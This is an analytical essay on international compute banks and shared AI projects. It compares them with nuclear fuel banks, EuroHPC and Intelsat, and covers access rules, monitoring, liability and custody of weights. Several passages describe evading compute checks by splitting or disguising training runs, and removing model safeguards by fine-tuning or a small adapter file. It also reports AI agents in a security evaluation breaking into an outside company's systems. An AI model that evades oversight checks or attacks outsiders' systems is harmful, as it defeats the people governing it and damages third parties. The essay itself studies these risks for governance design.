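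Leaving the chips idle is also expensive because they lose value, whereas the uranium in Oskemen has gained value. If the chips lose their value evenly over a useful life of five years, the bank writes off $30 million a year, or about 70 cents per chip per hour. With JUPITER's six-year life, the loss is $25 million a year. If prices for equivalent hardware fall by 30% a year, the rate Gomes quotes from Stanford, the chips lose $45 million in the first year and are worth about $74 million after two.

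New chips also arrive while a public body is still installing the old ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) prices training runs at October 2025 rental rates for Nvidia's B200, which is a generation newer than JUPITER's chips. Customers could therefore rent the B200 a month before JUPITER reached one exaflop.

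### Three ways to keep the reserve current

The bank could replace a fifth of its chips each year. At constant prices, this would cost $30 million a year for as long as the bank exists. It would keep the bank's 4,800 chips reasonably modern, but it would not stop the bank's share of frontier compute from shrinking.

To keep that share under fivefold growth, the bank would have to enlarge its stock fivefold every year. Even if hardware became 30% cheaper each year and every old chip stayed in service, the bank would have to spend about $420 million in the first year, $1.5 billion in the second and $5.1 billion in the third. The third year alone would cost more than the EU's entire contribution to EuroHPC for 2021–2027.

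Because its chips would need continual replacement, a compute bank would depend on its members and on the chip supplier. The uranium bank raised its money once, and donors that later changed their minds could not take the uranium back. A compute bank that needed new money every year would give each large donor a say in whether it survived. Whichever government controlled the supplier would also have to approve the export of each delivery.

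**Reserved capacity.** The bank could pay a commercial provider for the right to use some of the provider's chips instead of owning its own. The provider would replace old hardware as part of its normal business, and the contract could specify an amount of computing rather than a model of chip. The EU already allows this for gigafactories, through a guaranteed purchase of computing time for at least five years.

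JUPITER's €500 million cost, spread over six years and 24,000 superchips, works out to roughly €0.40 per chip-hour if the machine runs continuously. At that rate, 4,800 chips would cost about €17 million a year. A commercial provider would add a profit margin, and if it had to keep the chips idle in case of a crisis, it would charge for them as if they were in use.

A cheaper contract would let the provider sell the time to other customers and interrupt them when a state needed it. EuroHPC has a similar rule. When the EU asks, the Executive Director must grant direct access for emergency services, crisis management, or work that the EU considers essential for its security and defence. Researchers can therefore use the reserve until somebody needs it, and then they have to wait. A bank could hold the same right over several data centres in different countries.

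The bank's weakness is that it holds only a provider's promise. The provider has the machines, and its government could order it to refuse a particular state. Most of the world's GPU capacity is in the United States, so many contracts would depend on the US government. Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance deals with the same problem by having the supplier's government promise in advance not to block supply. The EU deals with it by requiring gigafactories to be on its own territory and European owners to control the company that represents each consortium, but this does little for states outside Europe.

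**Purchase commitments.** The bank could also order the next generation of chips before it goes on sale. The 2026 amendment lets EuroHPC set up framework contracts for advanced AI processors, which gigafactory consortia can use for their own orders. An early order could be very valuable in a shortage. The bank would pay a deposit and later the full price. If demand had fallen by then, it might have to take chips it could have bought for less elsewhere.

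A compute bank would also depend on the manufacturer's timetable. JUPITER's plan included a smaller module with Rhea, a processor designed in Europe, which EuroHPC called "brand new" in 2023. According to heise online's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated*, the processors would not be available until 2026 or 2027, and the delays had already left the design out of date. EuroHPC could open the machine without the module because it provides only about 0.5% of JUPITER's computing power. A bank that had promised a reserve built entirely on one future chip would have had nothing to supply during a delay like this.

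Advance chip orders cannot immediately help a state that loses access, because the chips have yet to arrive and the state would still need somewhere to install them. They are better suited to restocking. Of the three methods, interruptible capacity in several countries looks the most practical, but a state that distrusts all the likely host governments has little reason to rely on it.

### What older chips can still do

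The comparisons so far are with the frontier, but a state that has lost its supply may need much less compute. The bank's stock shrinks relative to the largest training runs but can still do as many calculations as before. If 4,800 H100s worked as fast as the same number of JUPITER's superchips, they could repeat GPT-4's training run in about ten weeks, even three years after the bank bought them.

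A run that size should also produce more capable models over time as developers find better training methods, and Scher and colleagues stress that this improvement is rapid. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train. On the same assumptions, the bank's chips could supply that in about two weeks, although a developer would need more time for experiments and failed runs.

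Inference is an even better use for older chips. A hospital or tax office that relies on an AI model mainly needs the service to continue, and for many tasks last year's model would do. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen very quickly, and older chips benefit too when the drop comes from smaller models and better software. But older chips use more electricity per answer than new ones, fail more often as they age and may have too little memory for the largest models.

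A compute reserve could therefore work for a state that wants to keep ordinary services running, provided it also has a model to run. It would be much less useful to a state that wants to train frontier models. Since chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them, even a reserve for inference would make more sense as a working data centre that gives priority to emergencies than as a warehouse of unused chips.

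## Deciding what users of shared compute may run

A power station that buys low-enriched uranium has one use for it, and the IAEA knows that use before the uranium leaves the warehouse. By contrast, the same thousand GPUs can train a model of protein structures one week and a model that breaks into computers the next, and nobody could tell afterwards by examining the chips. The IAEA makes one decision per sale, and has apparently never had to make such a decision. An international compute bank would run a busy data centre, so it would have to approve new jobs every week and keep monitoring them after approval.

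EuroHPC already makes decisions of this kind, although its users mostly come from countries on good terms with each other.

### One application to EuroHPC

Suppose a biotechnology start-up in Estonia wants 200,000 GPU-hours to train a protein model. (A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.) It is eligible because it is based in an EU member state. For its older machines, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including Israel, Tunisia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The computing centres that host the machines can be stricter, as the Italian centre Cineca warns applicants in *EuroHPC Projects*.

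The start-up then chooses a route based on how much compute it needs. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes the quickest route, LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* describes the middle one, and EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes the largest.

| Route | Size | Review | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small, for one to three months | Eligibility and technical check, in order of arrival | Up to 2 working days |
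| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | In order of arrival | Up to 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours, for up to a year | Evaluation of each proposal | After one of two cut-off dates a month |

The start-up needs 200,000 GPU-hours, so it has to use the Large Scale route, where reviewers judge the project itself. In a 2024 call for AI projects, reviewers scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria, and a proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 in total to pass (EuroHPC JU, 2024). For EuroHPC JU's regular research calls, a committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals by scientific and technical excellence. This ranking is a good way to find strong projects, but it may not screen out dangerous ones, which can also be scientifically excellent.

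Some applicants skip the review. Start-ups that have won a particular EU innovation award get priority without further evaluation, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). The Governing Board can also reserve computing time for projects it considers strategic for the EU. *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (EuroHPC JU, 2024) reserved time for Destination Earth, which is building a digital model of the planet.

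EuroHPC's 2021 regulation (original text on EUR-Lex) requires use of its machines to "focus on civilian applications" but does not ban military work outright, and the preamble accepts cybersecurity work that also has military uses. EuroHPC JU (2021) set a stricter rule for customers who pay for commercial use, limiting them to civilian applications and excluding countries and people under an EU embargo. But the EU can claim direct access for its own security and defence, and the Council of the European Union has since let the Governing Board write separate rules for security projects on gigafactories.

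These exceptions are workable because the EU decides whose security counts. In a worldwide bank, one member's defence project could threaten another member. The bank would probably have to ban military work altogether, and its members would then argue about whether a tool that finds software flaws is military.

Once the start-up has its hours, its published duties are light. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* requires it to acknowledge EuroHPC in its publications, help publicise the results and submit a final report. The host's yearly audit covers running costs and hours used, so an auditor could detect that a user took too many hours but not that it spent them on an unapproved model.

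The regulation's articles on use and access set no penalty for switching projects and leave the detailed conditions to the Governing Board. A host can presumably close a start-up's account easily, but closing a government's account is a diplomatic act. An AI bank would therefore need to specify the penalties and who imposes them before it admitted anyone.

### What an operator can learn without reading the data

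*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares companies that rent out compute with airlines and banks, which governments already require to identify customers, keep records and turn some people away. It argues that a compute provider can learn who the customer is, how much compute a job has used and roughly what type of job it is, mostly from information the provider already collects for billing and maintenance.

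Identifying a customer starts with the account and the payment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes fuller checks that also cover the customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose. These checks make it harder for a customer to hide behind a shell company.

The provider can estimate the amount of compute with one multiplication:

*compute used = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved*

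The bill lists the number of chips used and how long they ran. Training commonly uses 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the 8-bit arithmetic used for JUPITER's rating of 80 exaflops. Each JUPITER chip performs about 4×10^14 operations a second at 40% of its 16-bit peak. At that rate, the start-up's 200,000 GPU-hours would come to about 2.9×10^23 FLOP, or roughly 3% of the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act.

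Power use and network traffic differ by type of job. When thousands of chips train one model, they exchange updates constantly, so both stay high for days or weeks. When a model serves the public, both rise and fall with the number of requests. Ansari reports that software trained on such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

The provider can do all this without opening the customer's files, but it won't know what the model is for. A protein model and a cyber-attack model of similar design and size could leave almost the same records. Heim and colleagues accept that, without direct access to the code and data, a provider cannot currently check what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

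### Getting round the checks

A user can split a large training run into small jobs by saving the weights at the end of each job and resuming from them in the next. On JUPITER's chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million GPU-hours at that speed, or about 140 allocations at the Fast Lane limit. A bank that examined each job separately might never notice the total.

The bank can add up each customer's hours within its own data centres. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to do this and issue warnings when the total reaches fixed fractions of a legal threshold. However, the bank cannot count hours that the same customer buys from another provider unless that provider shares its records.

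A user can also disguise a job. Nobody has systematically tested the 95% figure against deliberately disguised training, and Ansari notes that accuracy falls when a user spreads training across several providers. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose users declare 1,000 jobs as physics simulations, and ten of them are really AI training. If the software is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job, it will flag nine or ten of the disguised jobs and about 50 honest ones. About five out of six alarms would be false, and staff would have to investigate every alarm.

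Fine-tuning is probably the hardest use to screen because it needs so little compute. The Fast Lane limit of 50,000 GPU-hours is about 7.2×10^22 FLOP, or 0.7% of the AI Act threshold. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it could be enough to adapt an open-weight model to write malicious software. Running the adapted model would look like ordinary inference. Checks based on compute use would therefore catch the largest projects but could miss more dangerous small ones.

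Unlike an outside inspector, a bank holds the finished weights on its own storage, so it can refuse to release them until its staff have tested the model. Testing would catch some of the fine-tuned models that size limits miss. It would also give the bank's staff access to the model, which some users would refuse.

### Checks built into the hardware

Ansari rates 20 possible hardware checks by how close they are to working. Billing records and site electricity metering are usable today, though metering is only a rough guide. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average during training. JUPITER draws about 100 times as much, so a run like BLOOM's would barely show in JUPITER's electricity bill. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they raise false alarms.

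A meter on the chip would be more precise. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits each check a licence and count down an allowance, and the chip stops working when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would use less than 1% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined user might tamper with them.

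Nobody has a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter, according to an assessment that Ansari cites. Another estimate is that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have it. If chip makers started now, enough chips would have the meter between 2032 and 2034. Ansari concludes that the checks a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready.

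Tamper-proof metering matters less for a bank than for a treaty under which inspectors would have to check chips in national hands, because a bank can count the hours on its own machines. Its members might still want a meter that the bank's staff could not alter, if they suspected the staff of favouring one country. But even a perfect meter would only count operations, and the bank would still have to find out what the operations were for.

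### Rival states on the same machine

An inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium without learning anything valuable to a rival government. To inspect AI work, however, an inspector would need to see the training code, data and weights, which a rival would want.

EuroHPC avoids much of this conflict because most of its users do not need secrecy. Researchers who get free computing time must generally share their results openly, though small companies working on their own innovations are exempt. The regulation also obliges hosts to protect trade secrets. A government training a model for its intelligence service would hardly agree to publish it or to let staff from a rival state read the data.

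Even billing records would reveal to other members how far a government's AI programme had got, because they list the date, length and size of each training run. The bank would have to withhold those records from other members, including the ones that paid for the machine.

Confidential computing might eventually help. The chip runs the job in a protected area that the operator cannot read, and produces a signed statement about what ran there. A government could then prove, for example, that it had used only an approved dataset, without handing the dataset over. Heim and colleagues think more research may make this possible. The members would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which would almost certainly be under the jurisdiction of one of them.

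Until then, the bank could restrict what users may do in secret. A state that refused inspection could still run models the bank had already tested and keep its questions and answers private, but it could not train or fine-tune anything. A state that wanted to train would have to let a small group of vetted staff examine the code, the data and the finished model. I expect many governments would accept the terms for running models, but those most interested in frontier training are probably the least willing to accept inspection.

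### Who approves a job

Under EuroHPC's statutes on EUR-Lex, as adopted in 2021, members of its Governing Board first try to reach consensus and vote only if they fail. The EU has half the votes and must cast them together, so nothing can pass without it. General decisions also need at least half of the participating states' votes. Absent states count towards the total, so staying away has the same effect as voting against. With 36 states, a decision needs 18 of them in favour.

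Decisions about buying and operating a particular machine need 75% of all votes, and the states' half of the votes is divided according to what each contributed. The EU paid for half of JUPITER, and German governments paid for the rest. If votes follow that split, the EU and Germany can each block a decision about the machine.

No group of government representatives could apply such rules to every job. The Large Scale route alone has about 24 cut-off dates a year. EuroHPC leaves most applications to expert reviewers and staff, who work from rules that the Governing Board has approved. An AI bank could use any of these rules, with different consequences:

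| Rule | Speed | Who can block a job |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Slowest, possibly never | Any single member |
| Majority, one vote per state | Weeks or months | About half the members acting together |
| Votes weighted by contribution | Weeks or months | The largest contributors, perhaps one alone |
| Technical staff applying written criteria | Days | The official in charge |

A consensus rule would be useless to a state in an emergency, because the government that had cut it off might well be a member and could veto its request. Weighted votes would help attract money from the richest governments, but a state that joined the bank to depend less on one of them could find that government blocking its jobs.

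Letting staff decide looks best for routine requests. The IAEA's Director General already decides on uranium requests by written criteria, and an official can look up whether a safeguards issue is before the Board. But judging whether a use of compute carries a serious risk of misuse is harder to reduce to a factual check, and governments will try to influence whoever decides. One workable compromise would be for members to vote on the criteria and on the few very large training runs, and for staff to decide the rest.

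Stopping a job needs a faster procedure than starting one. If a model is attacking somebody's network, a vote next month is too late, so one duty officer should be able to halt the job. The same power could be used to cut off an unpopular government's access to the compute, so each halt could lapse after a few days unless the members confirmed it.

### When a user's agents attack someone

An AI agent is a model that can take actions by itself, such as running programs or sending messages over a network. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents in one of its security evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An organisation that runs AI agents, including an international bank, can therefore become the source of an attack on an outsider.

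OpenAI had made the models and was running the evaluation, so it was fairly clear whom to hold responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign in a compute bank, where a company in one country may have made the model and a ministry in another may have started the agents, on the bank's chips and with its staff's approval. The uranium bank avoids this problem by making the buyer liable once the material has left, but AI agents can do damage over a network without leaving the bank's building.

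EuroHPC's rules only partly cover liability for shared machines. Every hosting agreement must set liability conditions for operating the machine, under EU law and, where that has gaps, the law of the host country. When a gigafactory has sites in several countries, the Council of the European Union also requires the consortium's agreement to divide liability between the hosts. These agreements settle who pays among their signatories. A company attacked from the machine would not be a signatory, and would presumably have to bring a claim under ordinary national law.

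Victims may be unable to sue a worldwide body, because international organisations often have immunity from national courts. Even EuroHPC's regulation allows an agreement on privileges and immunities with the country where it has its seat. If an AI bank had full immunity, its victims would depend on its goodwill for compensation. The bank could instead agree in advance to arbitration and keep a fund to pay claims.

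The user should probably pay first, since they chose the task. The bank should pay if it skipped a check it had promised to make, or left a job running after a warning. But if the bank is liable only for dangers it knew about, it has a reason not to look for them. Its rules would therefore need to set a minimum level of checking and make the bank liable for falling short of it, regardless of what it knew.

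The bank would also need records that show whose computing job caused the damage. Heim and colleagues make the same argument for commercial providers, whose records can link an incident to a real person or company. But if the records lead to a government, it may claim immunity of its own, so the bank would do well to ask for a deposit or insurance before allocating computing time.

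## A shared project that trains models and supplies them to states

A compute bank has to approve jobs because its users decide what to train. States could avoid the need for approval by training one model together. The project's staff would know what went into the model, and member states would receive the finished model instead of computing time.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, sets out such a project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in 2024 and posted in 2025. In this "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership", the United States, allied democracies and the leading Western AI and chip companies would build one very large cluster of chips, train frontier models on it and supply them to the members.

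Belfield compares the cluster to a central enrichment plant that makes low-enriched uranium (LEU) and sends it to power stations. The plan is therefore more like the enrichment center at Angarsk, where partner countries hold shares in a company based in Russia, than like the uranium bank in Kazakhstan. The bank buys LEU that others have made, whereas the partnership would have to train its own models.

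The first argument for a shared project is cost. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run in 2024 cost $10–100 million, and that the cluster cost roughly ten times as much. If past trends continue, a run will cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and few companies or governments could pay for the cluster on their own.

People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members pool money for particle accelerators. Belfield thinks the comparison fails because CERN's work has little military use. He prefers to compare the idea to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, the American-led effort that developed the F-35 aircraft. Each partner country belongs to one of three tiers, depending partly on how much it pays, and its tier affects how much technology it receives and how soon. He also notes that the programme is notorious for running late and over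 budget.

### Five phases

In the first phase, the governments would agree on the funding, the companies and the site. By then other customers would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the partnership would commit to buying the next one. Belfield thinks this would also suit the slow pace of public purchasing.

The cluster could be spread over several countries, perhaps using EuroHPC's machines. However, Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. Several sites would also make it harder to guard the cluster and to convince outsiders that no secret training was under way. He therefore favours putting the cluster in the United States, which has the electricity, most of the companies, and security agencies that would protect it.

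In the second phase, a pilot, the partnership would train one frontier model, test it before, during and after training, and give the members access. If the pilot worked, the partnership would repeat it in the third phase with newer chips and a larger model. The members would decide every year or two whether to continue, so they would not have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the start.

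In the fourth phase, private and national projects join the partnership. Chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and possibly to nobody else for a fixed period, but Belfield would not ban outside projects from training frontier models. The partnership would later pass its older chips to operators in member states. A company that stayed outside could still train smaller models. Belfield accepts that this would concentrate power by reducing perhaps four frontier projects to one. The partnership would come close to having custody of frontier AI only in this phase, since until then outside companies could train equally capable models.

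The fifth phase covers agreements with adversaries, above all China. Belfield would not admit adversaries to the partnership because he considers the risk of espionage too high. The partnership could still show them edited test results, or let inspectors in, to reassure them that it was not training anything in secret.

Adversaries would thus get reassurance but no models. Belfield also leaves open what poorer countries outside the alliance would receive. Many of the states with the most reason to fear being cut off for political reasons would be outside this partnership.

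### Access from the centre or a copy of the weights

Belfield describes two ways to supply the model. Users in member countries could have API access, with every request going to the central cluster. Or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed operator in each country. The operator, a company or a public agency, would adapt the model to local needs and sell API access in that country.

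API access is like importing electricity. It gives the centre the most control, but a ministry would have to send its questions to servers in the United States.

A licensed operator is more like a power station with its own fuel. It can answer requests faster, and it could keep running the model after a dispute with the US government if it had enough chips. A cut-off would only stop it from getting newer models, so sending a member the weights gives it much stronger assurance than API access. For the same reason, the partnership would find it hard to withdraw a model from a member that broke the rules.

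Under Belfield's plan, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would inspect national operators and oversee the central cluster and the transfer of weights. Membership might also depend on joining his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with certified AI rules could import advanced chips.

### How the allied project compares with the alternatives

Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven properties, with 1 as the best:

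| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are one researcher's judgements and do not show how far apart the options are. The allied project comes first on five properties and last on feasibility. That last place matters more than it appears to in the table, because the project would have none of its other advantages if it never started. Private projects come first on feasibility because they already exist.

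An allied project would require the US government to share something it might prefer to keep, and companies to give up some independence. Belfield proposes a partnership with those companies because nationalising them at market value would cost trillions of dollars. He expects the US government to want their willing help.

Several of the five first-place rankings also depend on the allies having real influence. Belfield thinks a project that includes several governments is less likely to make reckless decisions, and that a rival has less reason to fear a surprise attack from it. But he doubts that the members would vote. Consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by contribution all risk either deadlock or a decision against the United States. He thinks Washington would more likely make the final decisions after notifying or consulting the other members.

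The allies would have some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Members could also leave, and might threaten to build a rival project. Belfield considers that a poor second choice for them, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

He also recalls that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They had no part in its decisions, and after the war the United States denied them access to the bomb.

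A member could similarly pay for a share of an AI model without possessing it or controlling its use. If Washington stopped API access, the member would be in much the same position as a company's customer, except for any rights in its contract. It would therefore need either a binding obligation on the project to supply access, agreed before it paid, or a copy of the weights. The project could also divide the weights so that no government could run the model alone. Without protection of this kind, the partnership looks much more like a national project with foreign investors, and its lead in the table shrinks.

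### Two designs from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could buy access from existing developers, or pay them to build suitable systems, and then distribute the results, rather than train models itself. The paper compares the Collaborative to Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries, and to the IAEA's fuel bank.

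The Collaborative is closer to ElBaradei's reason for a fuel bank than Belfield's partnership is, because it is meant to reach countries that frontier developers serve poorly. Access could also be a reward for accepting rules, such as limits on military AI.

However, Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative could spread the benefits of AI without spreading the dangers. A model capable enough to help protect a country's infrastructure could probably help somebody attack it. Outsiders might imitate a widely used model by studying its answers, or copy its weights from the systems that deliver it. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. They also warn that access alone would do little for countries without the infrastructure and trained staff to use it.

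*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) puts more emphasis on keeping others from having dangerous models. MAGIC would be the world's only lawful developer of advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training runs above a compute threshold, and the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP. Cloud companies would enforce the limit under national law, and members would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

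That threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act, and JUPITER could reach it in about a day. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower it further as developers learned to do more with less compute. Members would therefore have to supervise ordinary research supercomputers as well as the largest companies.

MAGIC would be in a neutral, secure place such as Singapore and would keep its sensitive systems off the internet. At first it would share scientific results rather than models. For example, it would share a new medicine with every member after checking that the information was safe to release. This is a more cautious way to supply members than API access, because MAGIC chooses the questions and members receive the answers. In a footnote, the proposal also mentions a "compute bank" that outside users could access remotely while its operators monitored their work.

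Of the three designs, only MAGIC would give an international body exclusive control of frontier AI from the start. It would also make members less dependent on the United States. But the United States would have to close or hand over the world's leading AI projects, and Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether governments could be persuaded to accept the ban.

### Is a finished model like low-enriched uranium?

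Belfield's comparison depends on how much more work it would take to turn the product a state receives into something dangerous. We can calculate this for uranium. Most of the stock in Kazakhstan contains 4.95% U-235. By the standard formula for separation work, and assuming the waste still contains 0.3% U-235, enriching natural uranium to this level takes about 70% of the work needed to reach 90%, a typical weapons grade. A state that diverted the fuel would still have to do about two-fifths as much work as the supplier had done.

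The counterpart for AI is fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that users could undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. It examines whether a model would be harder to alter if it had never learned the dangerous material.

Researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the trained models on such texts. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general abilities.

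Even so, the attack on the strongest protection in the experiment used only 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion in the original training run. Because the model is the same size in both cases, the compute is in roughly the same proportion. The corresponding fraction for uranium is two-fifths. The 1/1,800 figure is not the exact share of compute needed to break the safeguard, since the filtered models still resisted at that point.

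A power station cannot enrich its own fuel, but a licensed AI operator can fine-tune a model with the same chips it needs to run the model. Giving a country weights and chips is therefore like delivering low-enriched uranium to a power station that has centrifuges.

However, fine-tuning does not always make a model much more dangerous. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this at OpenAI before the company published the weights of its gpt-oss model. They assumed an attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not have trained the model from scratch. Fine-tuning cut the model's refusals of harmful requests to almost zero and improved its results on many biology tests. But the fine-tuned model remained less capable overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High"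 risk level.

Centrifuges can keep enriching uranium until it reaches weapons grade, but fine-tuning may reach a limit set by the original training. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found signs of such a limit in three small models. Some could perform every step of a task but did not improve through trial and error, because they never produced a complete solution to learn from. A modest amount of training on how to combine the steps changed that, so the limit may not be hard to overcome.

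The outcome therefore depends on whether the delivered model learned dangerous skills in training. If it did, and safety training only taught it to refuse, it resembles weapons-grade uranium in a weak container, because removing the refusals makes those skills available. A model that never learned them is closer to low-enriched uranium. The first case is a serious concern for a shared frontier project, since its models would be among the most capable in the world.

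A central project could at least choose what its models learn. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of the training compute to filter the data, so the partnership could train a filtered model for national operators and keep an unfiltered one at the centre. Filtering would probably work less well against cyber-attacks, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to write and repair ordinary software.

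Researchers are also trying to put selected abilities in separate parts of a model so that the developer can withhold those parts. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), they have shown this only at small scale, and safeguards designed so that removing them would take something close to retraining are not yet robust.

### What inspectors would have to detect

Belfield wants inspectors to look for two violations by national operators: copying the weights or passing them on, and fine-tuning that gives the model dangerous capabilities. Dangerous fine-tuning would be particularly hard to catch because operators may also fine-tune the model for legitimate purposes.

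If a forbidden change took 0.05% of the compute used to train GPT-4, an operator with 4,800 chips like JUPITER's could finish it in about an hour and a half. An annual inspection would almost certainly miss it. Continuous monitoring might show the burst of activity but not its purpose.

One of the remote audits that Belfield describes for data centres would not help much. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply suggests that a chip is busy with undeclared work. But a national operator's chips are supposed to be busy, and the reply contains no information about what they are running.

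Inspectors could instead compare a digital fingerprint of the operator's weights with that of the original. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. But the operator could keep an altered copy elsewhere, or add a small extra file that changes the model's behaviour and leaves the original weights untouched. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers used such a file to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Inspectors would therefore have to check everything the chips load, not only the main file.

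Inspectors would also have to judge intent. The same review cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. A hospital might do this by accident, so finding a model that no longer refused dangerous requests would not prove a violation. Inspectors would need to test each adapted version before the operator put it into service, then make sure the operator was running the version they had tested.

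Some misuse would leave the weights unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. To detect such misuse, inspectors would have to read users' requests, which few governments would allow.

The partnership could make inspection much simpler by banning local fine-tuning. National operators would send their data to the centre, which would adapt the model, test it and return a version with a registered fingerprint. Inspectors could then treat any unregistered version as a violation. But a government would have to hand over its hospital or tax records to a cluster in the United States. If the US government cut off a country's access, that country could keep running its last version of the model but could not lawfully adapt it.

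## Dividing control of the weights among governments

Belfield's partnership would either send its members full copies of the weights or keep the only copy in the United States. As a middle option, the members could encrypt the weights and divide the decryption key among themselves, so that the weights could be decrypted only when enough members agree.

The philosopher William MacAskill includes this idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the note work in progress, does not currently plan to continue the research, and is sure that many details are wrong. In footnotes to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about whether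 such a project is desirable, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

### Intelsat and the plan modelled on it

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), votes depended on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so some European members also had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches,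 the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. The network reached every continent by 1969. New agreements capped the American vote at 40% from 1973, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding states. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

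The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models. Members would need its approval to use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a model. That threshold is a thousand times the limit proposed for MAGIC, and JUPITER would have to run for at least two years to reach it.

Three terms in the Forethought note concern custody:

- The project encrypts the weights and gives each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can decrypt them.
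- Half the project's computing capacity is in the United States, and the rest is in other founding countries.
- The leaders of every founding state have access to kill switches that shut down the data centres.

MacAskill qualifies the first term with "if technically feasible". Encryption and the kill switches are both meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. But the draft treaty in his appendix keeps only the rule about where the computers are, so governments that signed it would not have to divide the weights or install the switches.

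### Splitting a key into shares

In a footnote, Forethought suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented. The simplest version works because two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

Suppose the secret is the number 42, and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 13, and uses the line *y = 42 + 13x*. It gives each government one point on the line:

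| Government | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 55 |
| B | 2 | 68 |
| C | 3 | 81 |

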